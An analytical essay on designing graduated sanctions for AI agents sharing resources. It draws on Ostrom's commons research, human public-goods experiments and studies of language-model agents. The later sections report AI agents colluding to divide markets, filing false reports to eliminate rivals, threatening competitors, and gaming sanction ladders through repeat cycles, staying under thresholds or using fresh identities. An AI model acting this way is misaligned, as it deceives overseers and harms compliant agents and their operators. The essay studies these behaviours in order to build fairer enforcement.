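If flags never expire, an escalation ladder only delays sanctions on compliant agents, which would have a 98% chance of reaching a third false flag within a year. The pool's rule clears an agent's record after ten days without a flag, which lowers that chance to below 20%. The rule barely helps an agent that overdraws every day, because its chance of going ten days in a row without a flag is about one in a thousand.

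These figures assume that the detector's mistakes are independent from day to day. Suppose instead that the meter counts memory twice for one unusual kind of job, and a compliant agent runs that job every night. The enforcer flags the agent three days in a row and excludes it on the third. In the extreme case, one compliant agent in 50 gets a false flag every day and the others never do. The average false positive rate is still 0.02, but grim trigger and the ladder exclude the same agents, and the ladder only takes two days longer.

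Those two days are useful only if someone reads the warning and can correct the meter. Otherwise the record makes matters worse, because three flags look like stronger evidence than one even when the same fault caused them all. One remedy is to require a different kind of evidence at each step. The meter alone could justify a warning, while a fine would also require the job log to show an overdraft. Repeated meter errors alone would then never lead to a fine.

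### The Institutional AI experiment

In the most detailed test of a ladder on language-model agents, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to stop two AI-run firms from dividing a market. With the ladder in place, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

A fixed program checked the firms' public figures for signs of collusion: both firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time, their outputs staying unusually close for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, or a firm making mostly one product. When the figures crossed a threshold, the program opened a case, and a second program moved the firm along a ladder with four main states.

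| State | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warning | Public notice, no cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Sustained recovery, or credits for it |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A firm that made $1,600 in a round would lose $560 at the first level of fine, $1,200 at the second and all of it at the third. The fines are graduated, but even the lowest takes about a third of the firm's income for the round, whereas Castellón's irrigators paid a few pennies.

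Two consecutive clean rounds earned a firm a credit, which it could spend to lower its fine by one level. A firm could hold up to three credits, and they lost their value over ten rounds. The program granted relief only when the concentration of a product's market was 0.65 or less. It measured concentration by adding the squares of each firm's share of sales, which gives 0.5 when two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything.

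Every round, each firm's prompt included a notice of its status, its rival's status, and what it had to do to recover. The notice did part of what Ostrom thought a small fine does, by showing each firm that somebody was watching its rival too. The system also repeated any warning before every decision, so the firm didn't have to remember it.

Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 runs included at least one sanction or other enforcement action. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Firms received only 30 credits and used 24 of them. Only 12 of 256 requests for suspension went through, so the experiment barely tested suspension, though it tested warnings and fines thoroughly.

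The improvement held for all six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies. But the ladder didn't end collusion, which was still "strong" or "severe" in 24.4% of runs under the ladder, compared with 71.1% without any rule.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from escalation, because the ladder was introduced along with monitoring, heavy fines and a notice in every prompt. The experiment had no group in which the first detection brought one fixed penalty, and a flat fine of 75% might have worked as well or better. While choosing their settings, the researchers varied how prominent the fines were, how long fine levels lasted and how credits worked, but none of these variations replaced the ladder with a single step.

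The measure of success is also too close to the instructions. The notices told firms to diversify their products and avoid specialising, and the study then judged collusion by how specialised and concentrated the firms were. A firm that followed the notice would score well even if it had found another way to keep prices high. Profits fell by about 16% compared with no rule, but fines caused part of that fall, so it doesn't by itself show that firms competed more.

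The experiment doesn't measure over-punishment. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false positives low, but they didn't count how many warnings and fines went to firms that weren't colluding. One firm could make a product for $40 a unit while another paid $50, and a firm with a cost advantage has an innocent reason to make more of that product. If the program mistook this for collusion, it would repeat the mistake every round, because the thresholds and the firm's costs are fixed. Escalating only after repeated detections therefore wouldn't protect the firm.

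A firm in that position could not appeal. It could recover only by changing its production, which amounts to accepting the program's judgment. Recovery could also be slow. In one published notice, a firm in round 25 still faced a fine of 100% of profit and was credited with no clean rounds, although it was last fined in round 11.

### Agents that forget and agents that malfunction

The firms in that experiment kept notes and saw their status every round, but many agents do neither. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designed a ladder for such agents in a shared knowledge base, where they submit entries and vote on whether to accept them.

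Johnson's ladder runs from warnings through rate limits and loss of privileges to a ban. Each violation carries a weight, so coordinated manipulation counts for more than a bad entry. The ladder departs from Ostrom mainly by separating deterrence from containment. A warning may deter an agent with a memory, or an operator who pays attention, but it can't deter an agent that remembers nothing, so the system has to restrict what that agent can do. A rate limit slows a harmful agent whether or not the agent knows about it.

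Exclusion and rate limits still work on an agent that forgets, but a warning or a fine matters only if the operator notices it. Moving forgetful agents straight to exclusion would repeat the wrongful exclusions of grim trigger. Johnson instead keeps the early steps and notifies the operator at the higher ones, so that the operator can pause the agent, fix it and bring it back. The system also publishes each agent's status for agents and operators to look up, and Johnson doesn't accept ignorance of one's status as a defence.

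Malfunctioning agents need separate treatment because punishing them serves no purpose. An agent with a software bug might submit the same entry repeatedly or vote at random. Johnson would quarantine such an agent. Its votes would count for less and its entries would wait in a low-priority queue, but its violations wouldn't move it up the ladder. The operator can also start the quarantine by reporting the fault. If nobody repairs the agent within a set time, the ordinary ladder applies, so that a broken agent doesn't take up reviewers' time forever.

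Johnson's protocol uses the pattern of errors to tell a broken agent from a hostile one. Random errors suggest a fault, while a consistent bias related to the quality of the entries suggests bad intent. This test could misclassify both kinds of agent. In the computing pool, a bug that underestimates every job's run time would produce the same 8% overdraft every day and look deliberate. A dishonest agent could add random errors to its behaviour so that it is only quarantined. The time limit on quarantine restricts the second problem but not the first, which needs an operator who can show what the bug was.

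None of this has been properly tested. Johnson simulated 100 simple programs, ten of them broken, for 500 rounds, with 30 runs in each of two scenarios. No agent collected enough violations within the 50-round window to receive even the mildest sanction, and removing the sanctions changed none of the results. Johnson suggests that the thresholds may have been too lenient, or that the reputation system may have reduced bad agents' voting power before they reached the first sanction.

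The paper's tables nevertheless report that 3.3% of honest and broken agents received a sanction at the second level or above in one scenario, and 6.8% in the other. The tables give the same figures with sanctions switched off, when no agent could have been sanctioned, so the figures are not evidence of how often the ladder would punish the wrong agent.

### Free first offences

Any ladder that begins with a warning leaves the first offence unpunished. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) shows this more clearly than Harré intends. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players serves a year less in jail by defecting, whatever the other player does. It adds a penalty of λk years for each defection, where k is the player's count of defections and λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds 1, defecting no longer reduces a player's jail time.

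Suppose k counts only earlier defections and λ is 0.4. The penalties for the first four defections are then 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 years. Each of the first three is shorter than the year saved by defecting, and the fourth is longer. If the other player's behaviour stays the same, a forward-looking agent does best by defecting exactly three times and then stopping, which saves it 1.8 years in total. Harré, however, expects forward-looking AI agents to avoid building up penalties even if the first ones are light. Harré also suggests letting the count fade with time so that one lapse doesn't count against a player forever, but an agent could then wait for the count to fade and start defecting again.

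An agent in the computing pool could follow the same cycle by overdrawing every day until it gets a warning, complying for ten days until the warning expires, and then starting again. On average it overdraws for 2 days and waits for 10, so it makes 40 credits every 12 days, or 3.3 credits a day, without paying a fine. Overdrawing every day with no enforcement would earn 20 credits a day, so the ladder still cuts the agent's profit by five-sixths. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes for future testing to cover.

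A longer expiry period would reduce the profit, but many more innocent agents would be fined after a second false flag. If warnings lasted 50 days, the cycle would earn less than 1 credit a day. But an innocent agent with one false flag has a 64% chance of another within 50 days, compared with 18% within 10 days.

A second count, which totals each agent's warnings over a year, works better. With warnings that last ten days, a compliant agent in the pool can expect about 6 false warnings a year, while an agent exploiting the cycle would collect about 30. If the members fined any agent that received 15 warnings in a year, they would almost never fine a compliant agent under this rule, and would catch the exploiter in about six months. An agent that knew the limit could stop at 14 warnings and keep 560 credits a year. The members could reduce that amount further, but at some point recovering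 a few stolen hours of computing time would take more effort than the time is worth.

### Staying under the threshold

An agent can also avoid sanctions by staying just within the threshold that triggers them. If the pool's enforcer ignores readings up to 108 units to allow for honest misjudgments, all ten agents may settle at 108, taking 1,080 units from a pool that has 1,000. In the Institutional AI experiment, a firm could hold about 77% of a product's sales and still pass the concentration test for relief, because 0.77² + 0.23² is just under the threshold of 0.65. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing properly.

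Secret thresholds would make this harder, but they would also leave compliant agents unsure of what the rule is. It is fairer to publish the rule and the penalties, and to make some inspections unpredictable. The pool could also measure total use, not just each agent's, and lower everyone's allowance when the total exceeds 1,000 units. Johnson concedes that no rule about individual conduct can catch agents that each stay within the rules but together cause harm.

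### New identities

An escalation ladder works only if the enforcer can recognise an agent from one offence to the next. If an operator can register new agents for free, it can abandon each one at its first warning and never reach the second step. Grim trigger, which permanently excludes an agent after one offence, has the same weakness. Under either system, an identity lasts 2 days on average before its first flag and earns the operator 40 credits in that time. This is a reason to make identities cost something rather than to punish first offences harshly.

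A joining fee of 40 credits would cancel the average profit from each disposable name. A compliant agent pays it once, while an operator that keeps changing names pays it every two days. The fee deters as well as the smallest effective fine, which was also 40 credits at this detection probability, but honest newcomers must pay it too.

Johnson restricts newcomers instead. Their votes carry the least weight, they can't review others' entries, and their own entries get extra scrutiny until they have a record. This limits the harm from any one new identity, but an operator can create thousands, which together could outvote the established agents. So Johnson also calls for limits on how fast anyone can create identities and for registration costs that fall on the operator.

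The members could instead keep the record in the operator's name, so that a new agent inherits the old one's warnings. This stops the simplest evasion, provided that operators can't easily invent new names. But an operator with 50 compliant agents would receive one false flag a day on average (50 × 0.02 = 1), and it would probably reach exclusion on the pool's ladder within a week. The enforcer would therefore have to divide an operator's flags by the number of agents it runs, and escalate only when the result is well above the detector's false-flag rate.

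## Evidence from human groups whose power to punish was limited

Designers borrowed graduated sanctions from farmers and regulators, so the record of these sanctions among people is relevant evidence. Historians and field researchers have compared real communities where livelihoods were at stake, but those communities differed in many ways at once. Experimenters have changed one rule at a time and recorded exactly who punished whom, though mostly with students playing for small sums.

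### Graduated sanctions against strict ones

The most direct test comes from *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023), which had people share a common resource in a laboratory game. The punishment for taking too much was either strict or based on the offender's history of breaking the rules, and groups either chose their system or had it imposed on them. Graduated sanctions supported cooperation better than strict ones in the long term, and the results partially supported letting groups choose.

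Ostrom's account roughly predicts a long-term advantage, because people who receive a mild sanction need time to learn from it that others are watching. But this experiment graduated punishment only by the offender's record, so it supports warning an agent after a first overdraft of 8 units but not after a first overdraft of 80.

The field evidence is broader but less rigorous. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They also coded 77 cases by whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which of Ostrom's principles it met. Thirty-six cases had enough information to assess graduated sanctions. Of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions, 13 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 16 without them.

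Graduated sanctions had a moderate association with success, about 0.40 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match. The association was much stronger, at 0.79, for monitors who were users themselves or answered to the users. Of the 28 communities with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without. An AI designer who could copy only one feature of these communities would have better support for making the enforcer answerable to the agents' operators than for using graduated sanctions.

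A community without graduated sanctions may have had flat ones or none. The figure for graduated sanctions therefore can't separate the benefit of starting mildly from the benefit of punishing at all.

A forest's condition could also affect how much enforcement it gets. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with a guard were in worse condition. The study's explanation was that villagers hire guards and impose more fines once a forest is already in trouble.

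Writing graduated penalties into the rules may not be enough either. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had such rules, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well.

### The commons that rarely wrote ladders down

The strongest evidence against Ostrom's emphasis comes from De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*. They collected the surviving rules of 24 historical commons, some covering more than six centuries, and recorded whether each rule came with a sanction and whether that sanction was graduated. They also looked for "differentiated" sanctions, which varied with the circumstances or the offender. For instance, a theft at night might be punished more heavily than one by day.

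| | Netherlands (10 commons) | Spain (7) | England (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-making decisions that involved a sanction | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Differentiated sanctions | 1% | 27% | 0% |

Over half of the Dutch and Spanish decisions involved no sanction. De Moor and colleagues suggest that commoners who made their own rules understood the reasons for them and didn't need to be threatened as much. In England, where manor courts had more of the power, sanctions were much more common.

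These commons were supposed to have lasted at least 180 years, although the paper gives the English ones an average of only 153.6. Most were still long-lived, and few had written ladders of graduated sanctions, which is good evidence that a community can do without one. But the sample contains no short-lived commons for comparison, so it isn't evidence that ladders are unhelpful.

Rules can also be enforced more leniently than they are written. A historian who had only Castellón's rulebook would not know that its guards charged small fines and varied them with the case. De Moor and colleagues studied formal sanctions because informal ones leave no trace in the archives, so they could easily have missed graduated penalties like these.

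Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a graduated sanction. Ostrom's principle covers sanctions that depend on the context of an offence as well as its seriousness, and a higher fine for stealing at night seems to fit. If differentiated sanctions like this count, the Spanish commons look much closer to Ostrom's pattern.

De Moor and colleagues also conclude that commoners reserved graduated sanctions mainly for immediate threats to the resource. This conclusion rests heavily on one Dutch common, Coevorden, where 25 out of 99 sanctions concerned unbranded horses, badly buried animals and neglected fences and ditches. It is unclear from the paper whether the 99 are all of Coevorden's sanctions or only the graduated ones. If they are only the graduated ones, most of Coevorden's graduated sanctions concerned something else.

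Under Coevorden's branding rule, an owner who let unbranded animals onto the common paid one daalder. If he hadn't branded them within eight days, he paid another, and after a further warning he lost the animals. The commoners dealt with an urgent problem by escalating quickly without skipping the milder penalties, and an AI enforcer could do the same in minutes.

In 1704 Raalterwoold, another Dutch common, set a fine of two gold guilders for grazing sheep or cutting turf in protected marshland. Sworn members enforced the rule, and one who failed to report an offender had to pay four times as much. This penalty guards only against lenient enforcement, so an AI designer worried about over-punishment would want a matching penalty for false reports.

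Graduated sanctions probably help cooperation last, but many successful groups had few or none in their written rules, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. The results concern whether cooperation or the resource survived. They don't show how many people graduated sanctions saved from a wrongful or excessive penalty, and laboratory experiments are more useful for that question.

### Punishing those who cooperate

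*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) shows how people use an almost unlimited power to punish. In the study, 1,120 students in 16 cities played the 20-token public goods game that Teo later gave to language models. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and never learned who had punished them.

Students in every city punished free-riders to a similar degree, but the amount of antisocial punishment varied widely. Boston had almost none, while in some other cities it was about as harsh as the punishment of free-riders. The five cities below show the range.

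| City | Average contribution without punishment (tokens) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Muscat and Athens had the most antisocial punishment of the 16 cities. Across the cities, people contributed less where there was more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). In five cities, the power to punish made no significant difference to cooperation. Earnings also varied widely, since wasted punishment costs both sides.

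Wrongful punishment also seems to do more harm than deserved punishment does good. Players contributed about half a token more on average in groups with one more point of punishment aimed at free-riders. One more point of antisocial punishment went with a drop of 1.3 to 2.2 tokens, depending on whether the analysis allowed for differences between cities. These are correlations, and unhappy groups may punish more wildly. But antisocial punishment could easily cause the drop, because a player who expects to be punished for contributing has little reason to contribute.

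The game has no rule about how much to contribute, so antisocial punishment is not quite the same as a wrongful sanction. A player who gives 10 tokens and punishes another who gave 10 may be trying to get both to give 20. Herrmann and colleagues accept that some antisocial punishment had this purpose, but they think revenge is the more likely explanation in most cities, because people who had just been punished went on to punish cooperators more. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion and fare-dodging.

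When a round could have many stages of punishment, Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found no sign in the first stage of players punishing others who were more cooperative. They conclude that this antisocial punishment, as seen in the usual game, is mostly retaliation in advance. A free-rider who expects to be fined by a cooperator, and who will have no chance to respond, fines the cooperator at the same time.

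### When the punished can strike back

Giving people a chance to respond to punishment creates its own problems. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) added a stage to each round in which players learned how many punishment points each of the others had assigned to them. They could then pay to retaliate, but only against those who had punished them.

In groups that stayed together, players retaliated against 30% of the 91 sanctions. Most retaliation was at least as heavy as the original punishment, and in 41% of cases it was heavier. Contributions averaged 3.5 tokens without any punishment. With punishment and counter-punishment, they averaged 8.4 but fell to about 3 by the last round. In a separate session with punishment but no counter-punishment, they averaged 14.8 and were 12.5 in the last round.

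People punished less when they could expect retaliation, even though there was more free-riding to punish. Only 30% of punished players raised their contributions afterwards, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment on which Nikiforakis based the design. Contributions were more than double those in the game without punishment, but groups earned less than in that game in six of the ten rounds because they spent so much on punishing and retaliating.

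There were only six such groups, but the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reaches the same conclusion about earnings. Neither version counts undeserved sanctions separately. Fear of retaliation could have prevented some of them, but it clearly discouraged deserved sanctions too. Counter-punishment is therefore a poor substitute for an appeal, in which someone reviews whether the sanction was right.

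The damage from counter-punishment may depend on the setting. Andrighetto et al. gave players fixed identification numbers, so everyone could track what each of the others did from round to round. In Nikiforakis's game the numbers changed every round. With fixed numbers, counter-punishment didn't appear to lower cooperation, and groups that could talk contributed and earned more than groups that couldn't. The conclusion about counter-punishment is less secure because it relies on a comparison with earlier experiments rather than a comparison within one experiment. Still, the results suggest that an enforcer should explain itself and let the other side reply in words.

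### Letting the group decide who may be punished

A group can also limit punishment by forbidding certain targets. In *Who to punish?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2009), players voted on whether to allow punishment of low contributors, high contributors, both or neither. In 160 votes, no group allowed punishment of high contributors.

At first, groups were reluctant to allow any punishment. With experience, more of them allowed punishment of low contributors. *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), an earlier version of the work, reports that a minority never did. Groups that allowed punishment only of low contributors reached levels of cooperation and efficiency that Ertan and colleagues describe as among the highest in the literature on such games.

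This is the best human evidence that a limit can prevent one form of over-punishment, the punishment of cooperators, without giving up the benefits of enforcement. The limit worked because the majority outvoted the players who would have punished cooperators, and the rule bound those players. But the rule would not stop a group from taking far too much from someone who gave slightly less than the rest.

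In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let groups choose between allowing members to punish one another freely and voting for a formal scheme whose penalties they then designed. Groups could design a scheme that fined high contributors or was too weak to deter anybody, but with practice they chose schemes that targeted free-riders and deterred them.

When detection is certain, a small fine can be enough to make contributing the better choice. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, for example, a player gains 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it, so any fine above 0.6 tokens per token kept would be enough.

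Kamei and colleagues found that formal schemes were popular and efficient when they cost nothing to set up. When the schemes carried a fixed charge, players more often preferred to punish one another informally, and did better that way. The findings therefore don't support formal rules in every case. In software, however, a rule about permitted targets costs almost nothing to run.

### A punisher with a cap

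Marcin, Robalo and Tausch (2016), in *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, studied a role closer to that of an appointed AI enforcer. Three players repeatedly chose between keeping 70 points and contributing them. A fourth person, who took no part in the game, could spend up to 9 points on punishing each player who contributed nothing, and each point spent took 3 from that player. The punisher had to punish all such players equally and couldn't punish anyone who contributed.

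A player who contributed 70 points got 42 back, so defecting gained 28. The maximum penalty was 27, which still left a defector one point better off, and the punishers imposed penalties well below that maximum.

Punishers set lower penalties when their group's vote had put them in place. In groups where a majority had voted for a punisher and the vote took effect, the average penalty was 14.4% of the maximum, or about 4 points of the defector's income. In groups where a majority had also voted for a punisher but the experimenters imposed one, it was 40.2%, or about 11 points. Players responded more strongly to punishment they had chosen, so a milder penalty could achieve as much.

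Overall efficiency was the same under the mild system and the harsher imposed one. Groups that had chosen their punisher contributed more at first, but groups under the imposed system overtook them later. The experiment can't show what the cap itself achieved, because every version had one and the rules made it impossible to punish a contributor. It does show that people don't automatically use a cap as the standard fine, though some language models might.

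### Requiring more than one supporter

In *Cooperation under Alternative Punishment Institutions* (2009), Marco Casari and Luigi Luini tested a very light check on punishers. A request to punish took effect only if at least one other group member wanted to punish the same person. Cooperation was higher than when each player could punish alone.

*Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, by contrast, found that contributions were highest when one person could punish alone, lower when a majority had to agree and lowest when everyone had to agree. Collective decisions prevent one person from punishing a high contributor out of a grudge, but groups often failed to agree on punishing anyone.

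The two results may fit together, because a requirement for one extra supporter is much weaker than a requirement for a majority. Suppose four people watch a fifth. Each of them would wrongly punish an innocent person with probability 0.1 and would punish a real free-rider with probability 0.5, and they decide independently. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| Supporters needed, out of four | Chance that an innocent person is punished | Chance that a free-rider is punished |
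|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 94% |
| 2 | 5% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 6% |

Requiring a second supporter prevents most wrongful punishment, but also about a quarter of deserved punishment. Requiring more supporters after that prevents little further wrongful punishment, because little is left, and each one greatly reduces enforcement.

When several people punish independently, the total can be excessive even if none of them is harsh. If three players each take 9 tokens from a free-rider because each thinks 9 is about the right penalty, the free-rider loses 27. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* proposes avoiding this by giving one person in each group the power to punish. In its experiment, the sole punishers punished enough to sustain cooperation. The risk is that punishment then depends on one person's judgment. An AI system with several enforcers can avoid over-punishment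 by capping the total sanction for each incident.

### Punishing on doubtful evidence

In most of these experiments, players knew exactly what everyone had contributed, but real enforcers don't have such exact information. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni gave players reports of each other's contributions that could be wrong. Players were still very willing to punish. Once the errors were more than trivial, punishment no longer produced high contributions, and groups ended up worse off than those that couldn't punish. The researchers suggest that when information is poor, it is probably best to prevent sanctions, for instance by demanding a high standard of proof.

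Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner also varied the strength of punishment in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012). When the record of contributions was accurate, stronger punishment raised players' net earnings. When the record sometimes wrongly showed that a contributor had given nothing, punishment of the usual strength reduced net earnings, even over a long game. Much more severe punishment returned net earnings to roughly their level without punishment, because the extra cooperation made up for the cost of punishing.

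In this experiment, moderate punishment left the group worst off, so a moderate cap is not always the safe choice. But severe punishment did no better than none, and the average doesn't show how the losses are spread. A contributor whose contribution was misreported loses more when punishment is severe, even if the group as a whole breaks even. For the computing pool, these experiments suggest getting a more accurate meter before debating the size of the fine, and possibly leaving the weakest flags unpunished.

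### Findings that could carry over to AI agents

The findings that depend least on psychology should carry over best to AI agents, and the clearest example is a rule about who can be punished. The pool's payment system could refuse any fine against an agent whose reading is at or below 100 units, which would block the odd bias against contributors that Teo found in some small models. The rule wouldn't help an agent with a faulty reading, because the payment system relies on the meter, whereas players in Ertan and colleagues' experiment saw true contributions.

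The arithmetic of a second supporter also applies to AI agents, as long as the two decisions are independent, which rules out using two copies of the same model. Acting on bad evidence should also cause losses among AI agents, since a fine on an agent whose behavior was misreported is wasted whoever imposes it. A designer would have to measure separately how readily a given model punishes on doubtful evidence.

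Retaliation is less predictable. In people it seems to come from anger at the punisher or from expecting to be punished. Among AI agents, Teo's agents hardly retaliated, but MJ Rathbun did. A designer can at least prevent sanctioned agents from sanctioning the enforcer and give them somewhere to send complaints. Antisocial punishment varied so much between cities that nobody could have predicted the results in Athens from those in Boston, and it would be just as unwise to predict one model's behavior from another's.

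Much of the case for mild first sanctions depends on shame and memory. Herrmann and colleagues mention evidence that even a sanction that costs nothing and only signals disapproval can lead low contributors to give more. A language model may respond to a warning only while the text is in its prompt. The long-term advantage of graduated sanctions and the gradual improvement in groups' voting both depended on players remembering earlier rounds, but many AI agents don't remember earlier interactions.

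The finding about legitimacy is the hardest to transfer to AI agents. Marcin and colleagues' players responded better to a punisher they had voted for, and finding out whether AI agents respond similarly would take an experiment. But the agents' operators are people and organisations, and may care a good deal about having a say. If operators vote on the pool's penalties, they may repair an agent sooner after a warning, and the enforcer could then use smaller fines.

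## Review by a second agent before a sanction takes effect

In second-agent review, an AI agent that neither made the report nor chose the sanction examines the case and can block the sanction. The check takes seconds, so a platform could run it on every case. The reviewer has to catch lies as well as honest mistakes, such as mistaken flags, because an agent may gain when a competitor is removed.

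Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested both false reporting and the checking of reports in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. They built three simulated settings in which language-model agents compete for rewards and may report one another for breaking written norms.

| Setting | What each agent does | What earns it a reward | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Posts advertisements for a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
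| Chatbot | Answers the same request as a rival | Winning a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's policies and terms |
| Fishing | Takes up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake | Each fish it catches | A UN code for responsible fishing |

A run lasted up to 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the first two settings and 4 to 20 in the third. An agent that the system removed earned nothing from then on.

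### Agents that report their rivals

Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad ones by further training a Qwen3 model from Alibaba on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. The good agents got the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the bad agents were made bad by a prompt alone. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs, another hinted at getting rid of competitors, and the harshest explicitly told them to use reports to do so.

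The fine-tuned bad agents broke more norms than the good ones, as expected. In the social media and chatbot settings, their reports were also false much more often, although nobody had trained them to lie in reports or suggested it. One agent reported a direct competitor, reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened competitors or tried to recruit other agents to report a third agent. Agents built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B also filed mostly false reports in these two settings.

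In the fishing setting, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing hurts everyone on the lake, so even an agent that cares only about its own catch gains by reporting the agents that overfish. The computing pool seems more like the lake than like the advertising market, but that depends on its rules. If a banned agent's 100 units went to the remaining agents, each of them would gain from a false report. Incentives also didn't restrain the prompted agents. Those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that most agents were gone within three rounds.

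A report counted as false if a separate model, GPT-5 mini, had found no violation by the target. GPT-5 mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the rule-breaking agents that a more expensive judge identified, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. But it also judged the good agents' reports, so these misses don't easily explain why the bad agents did so much worse.

### Five rules for handling a report

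Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules, all of which remove an agent permanently once they find against it.

The first rule, Naive, removes every agent that anybody reports. When the bad agents were fine-tuned, it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the social media and chatbot settings.

In Checked, a second agent reviews each report. This agent, a very small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the norms, the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's reason, then answers 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a 1 leads to removal. A liar loses nothing when the checker rejects its report, so it can try again in the next round, and the platform has to run another check each time.

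Backfire permanently removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report, just as a grim trigger strategy permanently punishes a single defection. This discourages lying, but a reporter who makes one honest mistake gets the same penalty as one who runs a campaign of false accusations.

RepVote keeps a credibility score for each reporter instead:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v counts the agent's reports that the checker upheld, and f counts those it rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set α = 2 and β = 1, so each newcomer starts with a score of 2/3, as if it had already made two upheld reports and one rejected one. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total against the accused. When the total reaches 2/3, the checker examines the case, the reporters' scores change according to the result, and the total returns to zero. A single report from a newcomer is therefore enough to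 start a check, but one from an agent known for false reports is not enough on its own.

EscRepVote makes each rejected report cost more than the last:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the first rejected report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. An agent that makes three false reports and no valid ones loses credibility as follows:

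| Rejected reports | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

When agents have three rejections each, it takes two of their reports to start a check under RepVote and seven under EscRepVote. To get back to 2/3, each agent would need 6 valid reports under RepVote and 36 under EscRepVote.

The difference matters most for an agent that hides false reports among honest ones. If it files the honest ones first, it can make 100 false reports out of 300 under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote, without falling below its starting score.

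Over time, however, EscRepVote would also silence honest reporters, because rejected reports never expire. Suppose the checker rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports. The agent's score is 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.11 after 2,000, about the same as a liar's score after three reports. The simulations were too short to show this. A pool that runs for years would need to let old rejections expire, as flags do on the escalation ladder.

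### How the rules performed

Throughout each run, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of rule-breakers and the share of compliant agents that a rule had removed. They combined the two shares into a score, where 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. They tested 12 combinations, pairing each of the three settings with the fine-tuned bad agents and with each of the three prompts.

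| Rule | Lowest score | Highest score | Times first | Times first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 | 11 |

At the same share of rule-breakers removed, the best rule removed half as many compliant agents as Naive did.

EscRepVote is the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never fell close to chance. In eight combinations it also needed less checking than Checked did, because reports from known liars seldom trigger a check.

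Backfire came first more often. It always did so when the prompt hinted at abusing reports or ordered it, because agents that lie constantly soon get themselves removed. But with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot setting, it scored 0.72, worse than removing agents at random. Good agents sometimes report by mistake, and the small checker sometimes rejects a true report. Under Backfire, either error removes an agent that was trying to help.

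The simple check helped a little less consistently than Ye and Steinhardt report. They write that Checked beat Naive in all 12 combinations, but their table gives both 0.92 in the fishing setting with the harshest prompt. Small differences between the rules may also be due to chance. EscRepVote scored 2.76 on social media with fine-tuned agents in the main results, but 3.40 with the same settings in a further test with half as many runs.

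Removal was the only sanction in the study. EscRepVote escalates the loss of credibility for reporters, but an agent that the checker finds guilty is still removed at its first offence, whether it exaggerated a product's benefits or ran a fraud. The results are therefore evidence about wrongful sanctions, but they don't measure excess severity or test graduated punishments.

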